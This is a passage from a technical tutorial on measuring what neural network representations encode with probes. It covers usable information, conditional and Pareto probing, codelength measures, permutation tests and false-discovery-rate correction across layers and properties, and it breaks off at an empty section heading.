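*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that takes the reader's abilities into account. Its motivating example is an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. The message contains as much information about the plans as the decrypted version, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader without the key.

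They begin with a set of allowed predictors, called the predictive family V. For probing, V might be all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(T | R).

If H_V(T) is the same quantity for predictors that see no representation, the usable information (or V-information) is

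I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a number, with normally distributed error of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R².

Usable information does not satisfy the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a message increases the usable information for a reader without the key, and a network's layers can similarly encode a property in a form that a linear probe can read. For a given V, scores can therefore rise and fall from row to row of a probe map, and a probe can score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one or on the text itself.

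This definition answers the objection directly, but it requires accepting that the probe is part of the result. Under the mutual-information view, a linear probe and an MLP estimate the same quantity, and the MLP estimates it better. Under this definition, they measure different quantities, and neither needs to approximate the other. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

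A larger family also requires more data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from n examples, and this bound grows with the richness of V and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the definition of usable information refers to the best predictor in V, however many examples it takes to find. If a linear probe can identify each word and assign it a tag, that counts as usable information, even if the probe has to learn thousands of words separately. Usable information therefore does not solve the problem of memorisation. Researchers still use it, for example to compare representations in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

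### What a layer adds to a baseline

A layer might record only whether an ambiguous word such as "run" is a noun or a verb in the current sentence. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the word vectors. Subtracting the word-vector probe's score from the layer probe's score would give a negative number, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

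Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the probe both sources. If B is the baseline, such as the word's vector before any context, and R is the representation, they compute

performance on [B; R] − performance on [B; 0],

where the brackets join two vectors into one and 0 is a vector of zeros that takes the place of the representation. With cross-entropy as the measure of performance, this estimates the usable information in R that is not available from B. If words are easier to identify from one layer than from another, that no longer matters much, because the probe has the word's vector either way.

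This step would be unnecessary for mutual information. A lossless representation contains all the information in the word vector, so subtracting the baseline gives the same answer as conditioning on it, as Pimentel and colleagues prove for the gain. The answers can differ for a limited probe, because a deeper layer may preserve the word's identity in a form that the probe cannot decode.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes. The table gives the usable information, in bits, beyond layer 0 (ELMo's word vectors).

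| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Neither selectivity nor codelength could show whether ELMo's first layer represents part of speech better than its second or just makes words easier to identify. Here, layer 1's lead on part of speech falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01 when the probe also has the word vector. At least half of the lead seems to come from information about the word itself, though layer 1 remains slightly ahead.

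The remaining lead of 0.01 bits may be too small to trust. A probe with both inputs could always ignore the word vector, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the subtraction figure. Yet for sentiment on layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.17 and the subtraction figure is 0.18. This discrepancy comes from a different dataset, but it is about as large as the lead.

Replacing subtraction with conditional probing changes the results more in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings. With subtraction, part-of-speech information appears to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the embeddings fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. Conditioning also reduces the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it does not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

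Instead of a word vector, the baseline could encode a token's position or an article's topic, and the result would then show what the layer adds to that. But the method only removes what the chosen probe family can read from the baseline. If a linear probe can use some information in the layer but can't use the same information in the baseline, the method will count it as added by the layer.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

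Some of the researchers behind the original objection soon proposed a compromise in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020). They agree that choosing probes for accuracy alone reveals little about a representation, but they show that choosing them for simplicity alone is no better. The simplest way to predict part of speech is to use one-hot vectors, which have one position for each word in the vocabulary and a 1 in the position of the current word. A linear probe on these vectors is a lookup table, and at low complexity it beats one on BERT.

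They therefore train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form the Pareto frontier. One representation is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity. They summarise a frontier by the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, which is finite only if the researcher sets an upper limit on complexity.

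For linear probes, the paper measures complexity by the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads, or by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The nuclear norm is small when the probe relies on a few directions with modest weights. For MLPs, the researchers shuffle the labels example by example and measure the probe's training accuracy. This shows how much the probe can memorise, which held-out accuracy on such labels does not.

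On part-of-speech labelling with the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The one-hot comparison may be flawed because training adjusts the one-hot vectors along with the probe, but the penalty applies only to the probe's matrix. Some of what the one-hot model learns may therefore not count as complexity. The comparison between BERT and fastText doesn't have this problem because both representations stay fixed.

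The researchers attribute this to the task, because a dictionary lookup already gets 72% to 87% of the part-of-speech tags right, which leaves little for context to add. They recommend harder tasks, such as predicting the whole dependency tree of a sentence. On that task, the hypervolume in English is 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT is also ahead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scores 0.25 and fastText scores 0.27. The Marathi treebank has only about 3,000 words of training data.

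Harder tasks make the differences between representations easier to see, but they don't settle how to measure complexity. *Pareto Probing* acknowledges that results depend on the measure, and that for a linear probe one can always choose a penalty that favours whichever probes one likes.

### Averaging over all the probes in a family

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, avoid selecting a single trained probe. They start from a probe specification P, which consists of an architecture and a prior over its weights, and calculate how probable the real labels would be if someone drew the weights at random from that prior. This probability is the Bayesian model evidence:

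evidence = ∫ p(labels | representations, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

The evidence penalises both very simple and very complex probes. Ten examples with binary labels have 1,024 possible labellings. Suppose a rigid specification can produce only two of them, each with probability 1/2, while a flexible one can produce all 1,024 with equal probability. If the real labelling is one of the two, the evidence is 1/2 for the rigid specification and 1/1,024 for the flexible one. Otherwise, it is zero for the rigid specification and still 1/1,024 for the flexible one.

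The evidence equals the product of each label's probability given all the labels before it, so −log₂ of the evidence is the length of an online code. In this code, Alice and Bob predict each label with a weighted average of all the probes in the family instead of a single trained probe. The variational code gives an upper bound on the same length if it uses the same prior.

Immer and colleagues score each representation by the highest evidence that any specification achieves for it, so the complexity of the probe can vary between representations. In their 28 tasks, random representations never scored higher than trained ones. A linear probe was enough for the random representations, but BERT sometimes did better with a non-linear probe. For some tasks on word forms and grammar, fastText scored higher than BERT.

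It is too strong to say that random representations encode no linguistic property by construction. If a word gets the same random vector every time it occurs, a probe can still memorise the word's usual tag. Model evidence, like codelength, penalises this memorising but does not rule it out.

The score also leaves out the bits Alice would need to tell Bob which specification she picked, up to three for a choice among eight. These are negligible with thousands of labels, but could matter with a few dozen. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes the more general criticism that a single number for the strength of an inductive bias gives no way to test competing explanations of what produces it.

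### Rankings that reverse with more data

Even with the probe and its training procedure fixed, the amount of data can decide which representation looks better. In an invented example, a probe on representation A needs 1 bit to encode each of the first 100 labels and 0.3 bits for each later label. On representation B, it needs 1 bit for each of the first 400 labels and 0.05 bits for each later label. The probe learns a useful rule sooner from A, but eventually learns a much better one from B.

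| Number of labels | Codelength with A | Codelength with B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 220 | 405 |
| 1,240 | 442 | 442 |
| 5,000 | 1,570 | 630 |

A has the shorter code at 500 labels and B at 5,000. B's loss on new examples drops below A's much earlier, at 400 labels. Between 400 and 1,240 labels, a researcher comparing losses would choose B and one comparing codelengths would choose A, using the same data and probes.

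*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) relates three measures to the probe's learning curve. The area under the curve gives the online codelength, and the curve's height at one training-set size is the validation loss. Mutual information corresponds to the height the curve would approach with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe.

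They found such reversals in real data. In one experiment, probes classified images of handwritten digits using raw pixels or features from one of two networks. The features of an autoencoder trained on the digits gave the lowest loss and the shortest code with 60 images, but the features of a network trained on photographs did better on both measures with 31,936 images.

They also repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. Codelengths here are in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.

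| Measure | Training words | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 461 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Codelength | 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Validation loss | 474,838 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Codelength | 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

Layer 0 gives the shortest code with the small dataset, and layer 1 does with the large one. Whitney and colleagues say that validation loss also selects different layers at the two sizes, but layer 1 has the lowest loss at both, by only 0.01 at 461 words. A probe map can easily combine datasets of such different sizes, since some properties have far more labelled examples than others. If the best layer for a property with 500 labels differs from the best layer for one with 500,000, the amount of data may explain the difference.

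To remove this dependence, Whitney and colleagues propose that the researcher first decide what loss would count as solving the task. They call this target ε. The surplus description length adds up only the loss above the target,

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the average loss on new examples after training on i examples, and the sum continues over an unlimited supply of data. A simpler alternative is the ε sample complexity, which is the number of examples a probe needs to reach the target. Both assume that more data never makes the loss worse, so once a probe has reached the target, additional data does not change the result. If it hasn't, the researcher can report only a lower bound.

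In the invented case, with a target of 0.1 bits, B has a surplus of 360 bits (400 × 0.9) and a sample complexity of 400. A never reaches that target, and its surplus is already 1,070 bits after 5,000 labels. With a target of 0.3 bits, A has a surplus of 70 bits and B has 280, so A ranks first. The ranking no longer depends on how many labels the researcher has, but it depends on the target, ε.

The target ε also has to be achievable. If it is lower than the uncertainty that remains given the full input, no probe can reach it and every representation has an infinite surplus. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as ε. For practical applications, they suggest basing ε on the accuracy the finished system needs.

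In their ELMo experiment, Whitney and colleagues set the target, ε, to 0.1 nats. With 461 words, no layer reached it. With 474,838 words, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while layer 0's surplus had passed 40,882 nats without reaching the target. These figures depend on the probe's architecture and training settings, which they acknowledge could make the method less robust.

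### What each measure takes as given

Of these measures, only mutual information is defined without a probe, and it cannot distinguish one lossless representation from another. The others can, because they measure what a particular kind of learner can do with a representation. The representation and the probe therefore cannot be separated, but a researcher can use the same probe setup for every representation being compared and report what it was.

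| Measure | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | Nothing in the definition, but every estimate depends on a probe and a dataset |
| Selectivity | The random labels, the probe and the training data |
| Usable information | The family of probes |
| Conditional probing | The family of probes and the baseline |
| Pareto hypervolume | The family of probes, the measure of complexity and its upper limit |
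| Bayesian evidence | The set of architectures and priors, and the size of the dataset |
| Variational code | The architecture, the prior and the size of the dataset |
| Online code | The architecture, the training procedure and the size of the dataset |
| Surplus description length | The architecture, the training procedure and the target loss |

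## When does a single probe result beat chance?

Selectivity, codelength and the other measures come from a limited set of examples and would differ somewhat with another set, so a probe that has learned nothing can score well by luck. To judge whether luck could explain a result, a researcher starts from a null hypothesis, a rival explanation that she tries to reject. The simplest null hypothesis for a probe is that the labels are unrelated to the representations. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

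The truth probe gets 57% of 200 balanced sentences right. Its p-value is the probability that tossing a coin for each sentence would do at least as well, which is about 0.028. Many researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The probability that the probe was guessing is a different number, because it also depends on how likely it was beforehand that the layer represents truth.

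The coin-toss calculation assumes that the sentences are independent and that the researcher tested one finished probe on them once. Many experiments have too few examples for a separate test set, so researchers use cross-validation, in which each part of the data (a fold) serves in turn as the test set. Every example then helps to train some probes and test another, so the errors are no longer independent. A permutation test avoids this problem by measuring how well the same analysis scores when the labels are shuffled at random.

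### How a permutation test works

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples. The representations and the frequency of each label stay the same, but any link between them is now random.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on the shuffled labels, including the choice of regularisation, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
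5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as good as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The shuffled-label control uses only the average shuffled score, while a permutation test also uses the spread of the scores. Suppose the real score is 60% and the shuffled scores average 50%. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the 10-point gap if the shuffled scores range from 48% to 52%, but not if they range from 38% to 62%.

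### Why the formula adds one

If the labels are unrelated to the representations, the real labels are one more random arrangement. The real score is then equally likely to hold any rank among all B + 1 scores, so it ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1). The ones added in the formula count the real run, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that the formula is a simple proportion once the original arrangement is included with the shuffled ones.

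With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles, 0.005 for 200 and 0.001 for 999. A probe that barely beats all its shuffled runs gets the same p-value as one that beats them easily. More shuffles also make the p-value more stable. If unlimited shuffles would give 0.05, 200 will typically give between 0.035 and 0.065.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving out the ones and using b/B inflates the false positive rate. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The mistake is more serious with strict thresholds, because a useless probe that beats all its shuffled runs gets a p-value of zero, which passes any threshold. In their genetics example, with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles for each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect.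 A probe map of 1,600 cells with 200 shuffles each would have about eight such zeros, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

### One hundred prompts and 8,192 numbers

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied this test to a probe trained on very few examples. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 prompts that conflict mildly with the values developers train into their models. Llama asked for clarification on 42 of them. On the other 58 it did something else, usually answering. Jalal-Kamali then trained logistic probes to predict which it would do from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

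Each representation has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always fit 100 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. The study therefore scores the probes by five-fold cross-validation. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so that always predicting the more common label scores 0.5 rather than 0.58.

Balanced accuracy rises from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20 and stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layers 36 to 76, with a peak of 0.866. Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times for each layer. From layer 16 onward, the probe trained on the real labels beat all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

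According to the paper, the probes beat their shuffled runs at every layer from 4 onward, which implies that layer 0 did not pass the test. Yet if someone guessed 100 labels independently, the chance of getting 63 or more right would be only about 0.006. The shuffled scores evidently vary more than coin tosses do, so the coin-toss formula would overstate the evidence here. The extra variation probably arises because the test folds share training data and each probe has so few examples to learn from.

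### What the shuffled runs have to repeat

Suppose a researcher tries ten penalties and reports the highest of the ten accuracies. If each shuffled run uses only one penalty, she is comparing the best of ten attempts with single attempts, and her p-value will be too small. Jalal-Kamali avoided this by choosing the penalty with a second cross-validation inside the training folds, so the test examples played no part in the choice, and by repeating this procedure in every shuffled run.

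With a separate test set, one can train the probe once and shuffle only the test labels, which takes less compute than retraining for each shuffle. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that this tests only whether one particular classifier beats chance, whereas shuffling all the labels and retraining tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that does. Shuffling only the test labels is not valid with cross-validation, because each label also affects the predictions for examples in other folds.

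A test that keeps the probe fixed can give too many false positives. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) uses probes to look for signs that a language model has trained on a benchmark's questions. Braun compared two tests on simulated data with no signal, where each should give false positives at most 5% of the time. The test that resampled the items but kept the fitted probe had a false positive rate between 3.0% and 8.7%. The test that shuffled the labels and refitted the probe each time had a rate between 2.0% and 2.5%.

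The same study shows that refitting the probe may not be enough. Braun estimates a baseline by training probes to separate two halves of a set of questions that the model should not have seen, then subtracts it from the probe's accuracies. The baseline depends on how the questions are split, but the shuffled runs treated it as fixed. When Braun estimated it again with different splits on real models, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. Allowing for this variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The second figure is approximate because the adjustment assumes that the baseline's errors are normally distributed and independent of the shuffles. Any estimated number in an analysis can cause the same problem if the shuffled runs treat it as fixed.

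### Thousands of shuffles for a ridge probe

Repeating everything for each shuffle takes a lot of computing. Jalal-Kamali probed 20 layers, so 200 shuffles and five folds required 20,000 logistic probes, not counting those used to choose a penalty. Braun found a way to avoid nearly all of this work for probes that use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights.

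To use ridge regression as a classifier, the researcher codes the two labels as +1 and −1. If X holds the training activations, y the training labels and λ the strength of the penalty, the score for a held-out example x is

xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ y.

Everything to the left of y depends only on the activations and reduces to one weight per training example, so the score is the weighted sum of the training labels. For example, three training examples might have weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. Labels of +1, −1 and +1 then give a score of 1.0. Shuffling the labels to −1, +1 and +1 changes the score to −0.4, and computing it doesn't require training another probe.

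Braun puts the weights for all held-out examples into one matrix, with zeros wherever two examples are in the same fold. Multiplying this matrix by a shuffled list of labels gives exactly the scores that a refitted probe would give. With 1,000 items in each of two sets and 2,048 numbers per representation, building the matrix took 6.51 seconds and each shuffle took 1.19 milliseconds, so 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds. Braun estimates that refitting the probes instead would have taken 1.9 hours.

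The shortcut is exact only if nothing in the matrix depends on the labels, so the researcher has to assign examples to folds without looking at their labels. Braun chooses the penalty on an inner split of the training data. If that choice uses the real labels, a shuffled run might lead to a different penalty and therefore a different matrix. To avoid this, the researcher can fix the penalty in advance, or build matrices for each candidate penalty and repeat the choice in every shuffle.

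Logistic probes cannot use the shortcut because their scores are not weighted sums of the training labels. The best weights depend on the probe's predicted probabilities, which are themselves a nonlinear function of the weights. Software therefore has to search for the weights step by step and repeat the search whenever the labels change. A researcher could run the permutation test on a ridge probe and report the accuracy of a logistic one, but the p-value would apply only to the ridge probe. Braun expects the two kinds of probe to rank layers in much the same order but lists this as still to be checked.

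### Examples that come in groups

A permutation test assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every shuffled order of the labels is as likely as the real one. This is often false when examples come in groups. Suppose a researcher has 50 statements, half of them true, and probes 20 tokens from each. All the tokens in a statement share a label, and their representations may be so similar that the probe classifies them all the same way.

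The 1,000 tokens then contain only 50 independent guesses, and the standard error of the accuracy is about 7 points. If the researcher shuffles the labels token by token, the shuffled scores will vary as though there were 1,000 independent guesses, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. An accuracy of 57%, which is actually one standard error above chance, will then appear to be more than four above it. She should shuffle the labels of whole statements and keep all the tokens of a statement in the same fold.

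Brain researchers have the same difficulty when they scan one person several times or study siblings. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes two solutions. In whole-block shuffling, whole groups swap places and the order inside each group stays the same. In within-block shuffling, observations swap places only with others in their group. A probing experiment needs whole-block shuffling if the label applies to the whole group, as "true" or "false" applies to a whole statement. Within-block shuffling suits labels that vary inside a group, if the examples in that group are exchangeable. Words in a sentence usually are not, because the tag of one word affects which tags can follow. Jiang's control for bracket depth is a form of whole-block shuffling, since it gave each sequence the whole series of labels from another.

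*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends this to nested groups, such as sentences inside documents. Its rules let two groups swap places only if they have the same size and internal structure. Documents rarely have the same length, so following this rule strictly leaves few possible shuffles. A researcher can instead treat each document as a single item and shuffle labels between documents of different lengths. But if the true labels are related to length, the probe may then reach significance just by detecting length.

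Winkler and colleagues warn that restricting the shuffles can make real effects harder to detect. Having few groups also limits how low the p-value can go. With ten documents, five for each label, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels everywhere normally leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged, so at least two of the 252 assignments match the real score and the minimum p-value is about 0.008. With six documents, three for each label, there are only 20 assignments and the minimum is 0.1, so no result can reach 0.05, however many sentences each document contains.

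### Choosing the null hypothesis

Rejecting the hypothesis that labels and representations are unrelated does little to explain why they are related. Jalal-Kamali also trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that read the same prompts but had not produced any of the responses. This probe predicted the large model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. The paper's explanation is that the prompts that led to clarification requests were more ambiguous, and that any competent model would represent this ambiguity.

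The small model's probe accounts for 22 of the 37 points between chance and the large model's peak. Prompt ambiguity could also explain some of the remaining 14 or 15 points, because the large model may represent the prompt in more detail. With only 100 prompts, each accuracy also has a standard error of around 4 points. Comparing the two probes' answers prompt by prompt would test the difference more directly. Changing the large model's activations gives better evidence that this information affects its responses. Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of response and added it at layer 40. On 50 test prompts, this raised the rate of clarification requests from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

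*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test their results against a network with random weights as well as against chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the analysis included a very large number of tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

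To produce a similar result in a language model, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations. At every layer, they calculated how strongly the main directions of variation correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe had some success at predicting sentiment. The researchers expect that correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, and they call this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network.

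The two cases are not entirely separate. A BERT with random weights preserves much of the information about words, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment of a review, so its activations have a real relation to sentiment. With 300 sentences, the individual correlations may be too weak to survive a correction, but with enough sentences some probably would.

The paper's proposed test uses the same formula as a permutation test. The researcher repeats the random-weight baseline B times, instead of shuffling labels, and counts how many random networks score at least as well as the trained one. This tests whether training contributed to the relation between labels and representations, whereas shuffling labels tests whether there is any relation. The test is valid for any B, but with the paper's 100 random networks, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.0099.

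No layer of the trained BERT differed significantly from random networks on sentiment, and only the middle layers did on part of speech. The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences and the part-of-speech test used 500. With samples of this size, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that training added nothing. On sentiment, the trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might confirm this advantage.

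In the paper's other test, linear probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The randomised versions of the model keep the trained embeddings but have random weights in the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone has an R² of about 0.45, around 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing the embeddings through the random layers lowers this to about 0.38 by the last layer. Probes on the trained network's final layers beat those on the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, and the paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain.

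To show that the later layers add something, the researcher has to compare them with the embeddings. Random layers lose some of the information in the embeddings, so a trained layer could beat all of them just by preserving it. An R² of 0.44, for example, would be far above the random layers' 0.38 but still slightly below the embeddings' 0.45.

The paper lists further null hypotheses, including networks with only some layers randomised, partly trained networks and random rotations of the representations. Rotations are no use for many linear probes. If the probe's penalty depends only on the sum of its squared weights, and the researcher does not rescale each dimension of the representation separately, the probe can rotate its weights to match. Every rotated run then gives the same score as the unrotated run, so the p-value is always 1. Rotations are more informative for methods that examine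 individual neurons.

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes a way to test whether a classifier uses relations between its inputs. The test shuffles the values of each input separately among examples with the same label. For a probe, each number in the representation would keep its relation to the label, but the numbers would no longer vary together as they did in the network. If the probe does significantly better on the real representations than on the shuffled ones, it must be using the way the numbers vary together.

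### Tiny effects in large samples

With enough data, almost any difference from chance becomes statistically significant. Suppose a probe classifies 52% of 10,000 independent, balanced test examples correctly. The standard error of accuracy under random guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points, so the result is four standard errors above chance and the p-value is about 0.00003. With 200 examples, the same accuracy would have a p-value of about 0.31.

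| Balanced test examples | Lowest accuracy with a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 59% |
| 200 | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% |

A probe with 52% accuracy on 10,000 examples gets 200 more right than expected from guessing. A small imbalance in the data could produce this excess, such as true statements being slightly longer than false ones. The p-value doesn't measure whether the effect is large enough to matter, so a researcher should also report the accuracy with its margin of error, here 52% plus or minus about 1 percentage point.

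She can also choose a stricter null hypothesis. If she decides beforehand that an accuracy of 55% or less would not interest her, she can test against 55% instead of 50%. The 52% result then fails however many examples she has. The truth probe's 57% on 200 sentences would also fail, because it is only about half a standard error above 55%.

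## How does false-discovery-rate correction work on a map of layers and properties?

A result that would be convincing for a single probe can easily occur by chance on a large map. Suppose a researcher tests every cell of a map with 50 properties and 32 layers at the 0.05 level. If none of the properties is related to the activations, she can expect about 80 false positives among the 1,600 cells. Even with only 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%.

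The best-known example of this problem is a brain scan of a dead salmon, which Bennett and colleagues carried out in 2009. They tested thousands of small blocks of the brain separately, and noise alone made a few look responsive. The effect disappeared after they corrected for the number of tests. A probe map likewise involves a separate test for each of its many cells.

### Preventing any false positive or limiting their share

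The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,600 cells, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.00003125. Each cell with no real effect has at most that probability of passing, and 1,600 times that probability is 0.05. The chance of any false positives on the map is therefore at most 5%, however the cells are related to each other.

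A researcher who uses the Bonferroni correction will miss many real effects. On 200 balanced sentences, a probe needs an accuracy of 56.5% to pass at the 0.05 level without the correction, and 64.5% with it.

False-discovery-rate correction accepts some false positives but limits their share of all positives. If R is the number of positive cells and V is the number of those that are false, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of V/R over repeated studies, where V/R counts as zero if there are no positives. An FDR of 5% allows about 20 false positives among 400 positive cells, or about one among 20.

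Bonferroni suits a researcher who plans to announce that layer 14 of a model represents deception, or to build a monitor that reads that layer, because her whole project depends on one cell. FDR control is better for someone who wants to see roughly where 50 properties are decodable and will retest the interesting cells on new data. She will lose some time to a few false positives, but with Bonferroni she might miss the weaker effects.

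### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The usual way to control the FDR is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, known as BH. For m tests and a chosen FDR level q, it has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the threshold k × q/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than its threshold.
4. Declare that result positive, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

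Suppose the researcher declares every p-value up to some cut-off c positive. If none of the m effects were real, about m × c results would pass by chance. If k results pass, chance could therefore account for a share of about (m × c)/k. BH sets the cut-off at the highest p-value for which this share is no more than q.

Here is an example with ten tests and an FDR level of 5%:

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | Within its threshold? | Adjusted p-value |
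|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.035 | no | 0.086 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.040 | no | 0.263 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.045 | no | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.050 | no | 0.770 |

Without correction, six of the ten p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni uses a cut-off of 0.005 for all ten and keeps two. Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) keeps five, because the fifth-smallest p-value is the largest that meets its threshold.

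The third result passes even though it misses its own threshold. With a cut-off of 0.016, we would expect 0.16 positives by chance, which is 5.3% of the three observed. Raising the cut-off to 0.024 increases the expected number to 0.24, but the observed number rises to five, so the ratio falls to 4.8%. A common mistake is to go down the list and stop at the first failure, which here would leave only two results.

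The last column gives the adjusted p-value, which many papers call a q-value. It is the lowest FDR level at which BH would declare the result positive. It is calculated by multiplying the p-value by m and dividing by its rank, but if a result further down the list has a lower value, that value is used instead. The third result starts at 0.053 (0.016 × 10/3), but the fourth comes to 0.045, so both get 0.045. Readers who prefer an FDR of 1% or 10% can apply it to the adjusted p-values without redoing the analysis.

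A result's adjusted p-value depends on the other results' p-values as well as its own. If the fourth and fifth p-values had been 0.5, the third result would have failed, with an adjusted p-value of 0.053. On a map of 1,600 cells, the BH cut-off is 0.0125 if 400 cells pass, but only 0.0003 if ten do. To pass at 0.0125, a probe tested on 200 sentences needs 58.5% accuracy, which is much closer to the 56.5% needed without correction than to the 64.5% needed with Bonferroni.

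### What the guarantee covers

BH keeps the FDR at or below q for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence between cells. The FDR is an average over many repetitions of a study, so the share of false positives in any one study may be higher or lower.

When many effects are real, the false discovery rate (FDR) is lower than q. For independent tests, it is at most q multiplied by the share of cells with no real effect. If q is 5% and half the cells in a map have real effects, the FDR is at most 2.5%.

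When no effect is real, every positive is false, so V/R is 1 if there are any positives and 0 if there are none. Keeping its average at or below 5% therefore means that at least 95% of such studies have no positive cells. In this case, BH gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni.

The guarantee doesn't cover individual cells, or a subset that the researcher chooses after seeing the results. Suppose a network strongly represents 10 of the 50 properties at every layer, with p-values below 0.0001, and doesn't represent the other 40 at all. If the cells are independent, BH at 5% will yield about 333 positive cells, of which 320 are real and 13 are false. The share of false positives is 4%, within the 5% limit, but all 13 are among the 40 properties that the network doesn't represent. A researcher who leaves out the ten obvious properties and reports the remaining positives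 will report only false ones.

In this example, the cut-off is about 0.0104. Positive cells do not each have a 5% chance of being false. A positive cell with a p-value of 0.008 is certain to be false, while one at 0.00001 is almost certainly real. Cells just below the cut-off are usually the least reliable.

### How many shuffles a map needs

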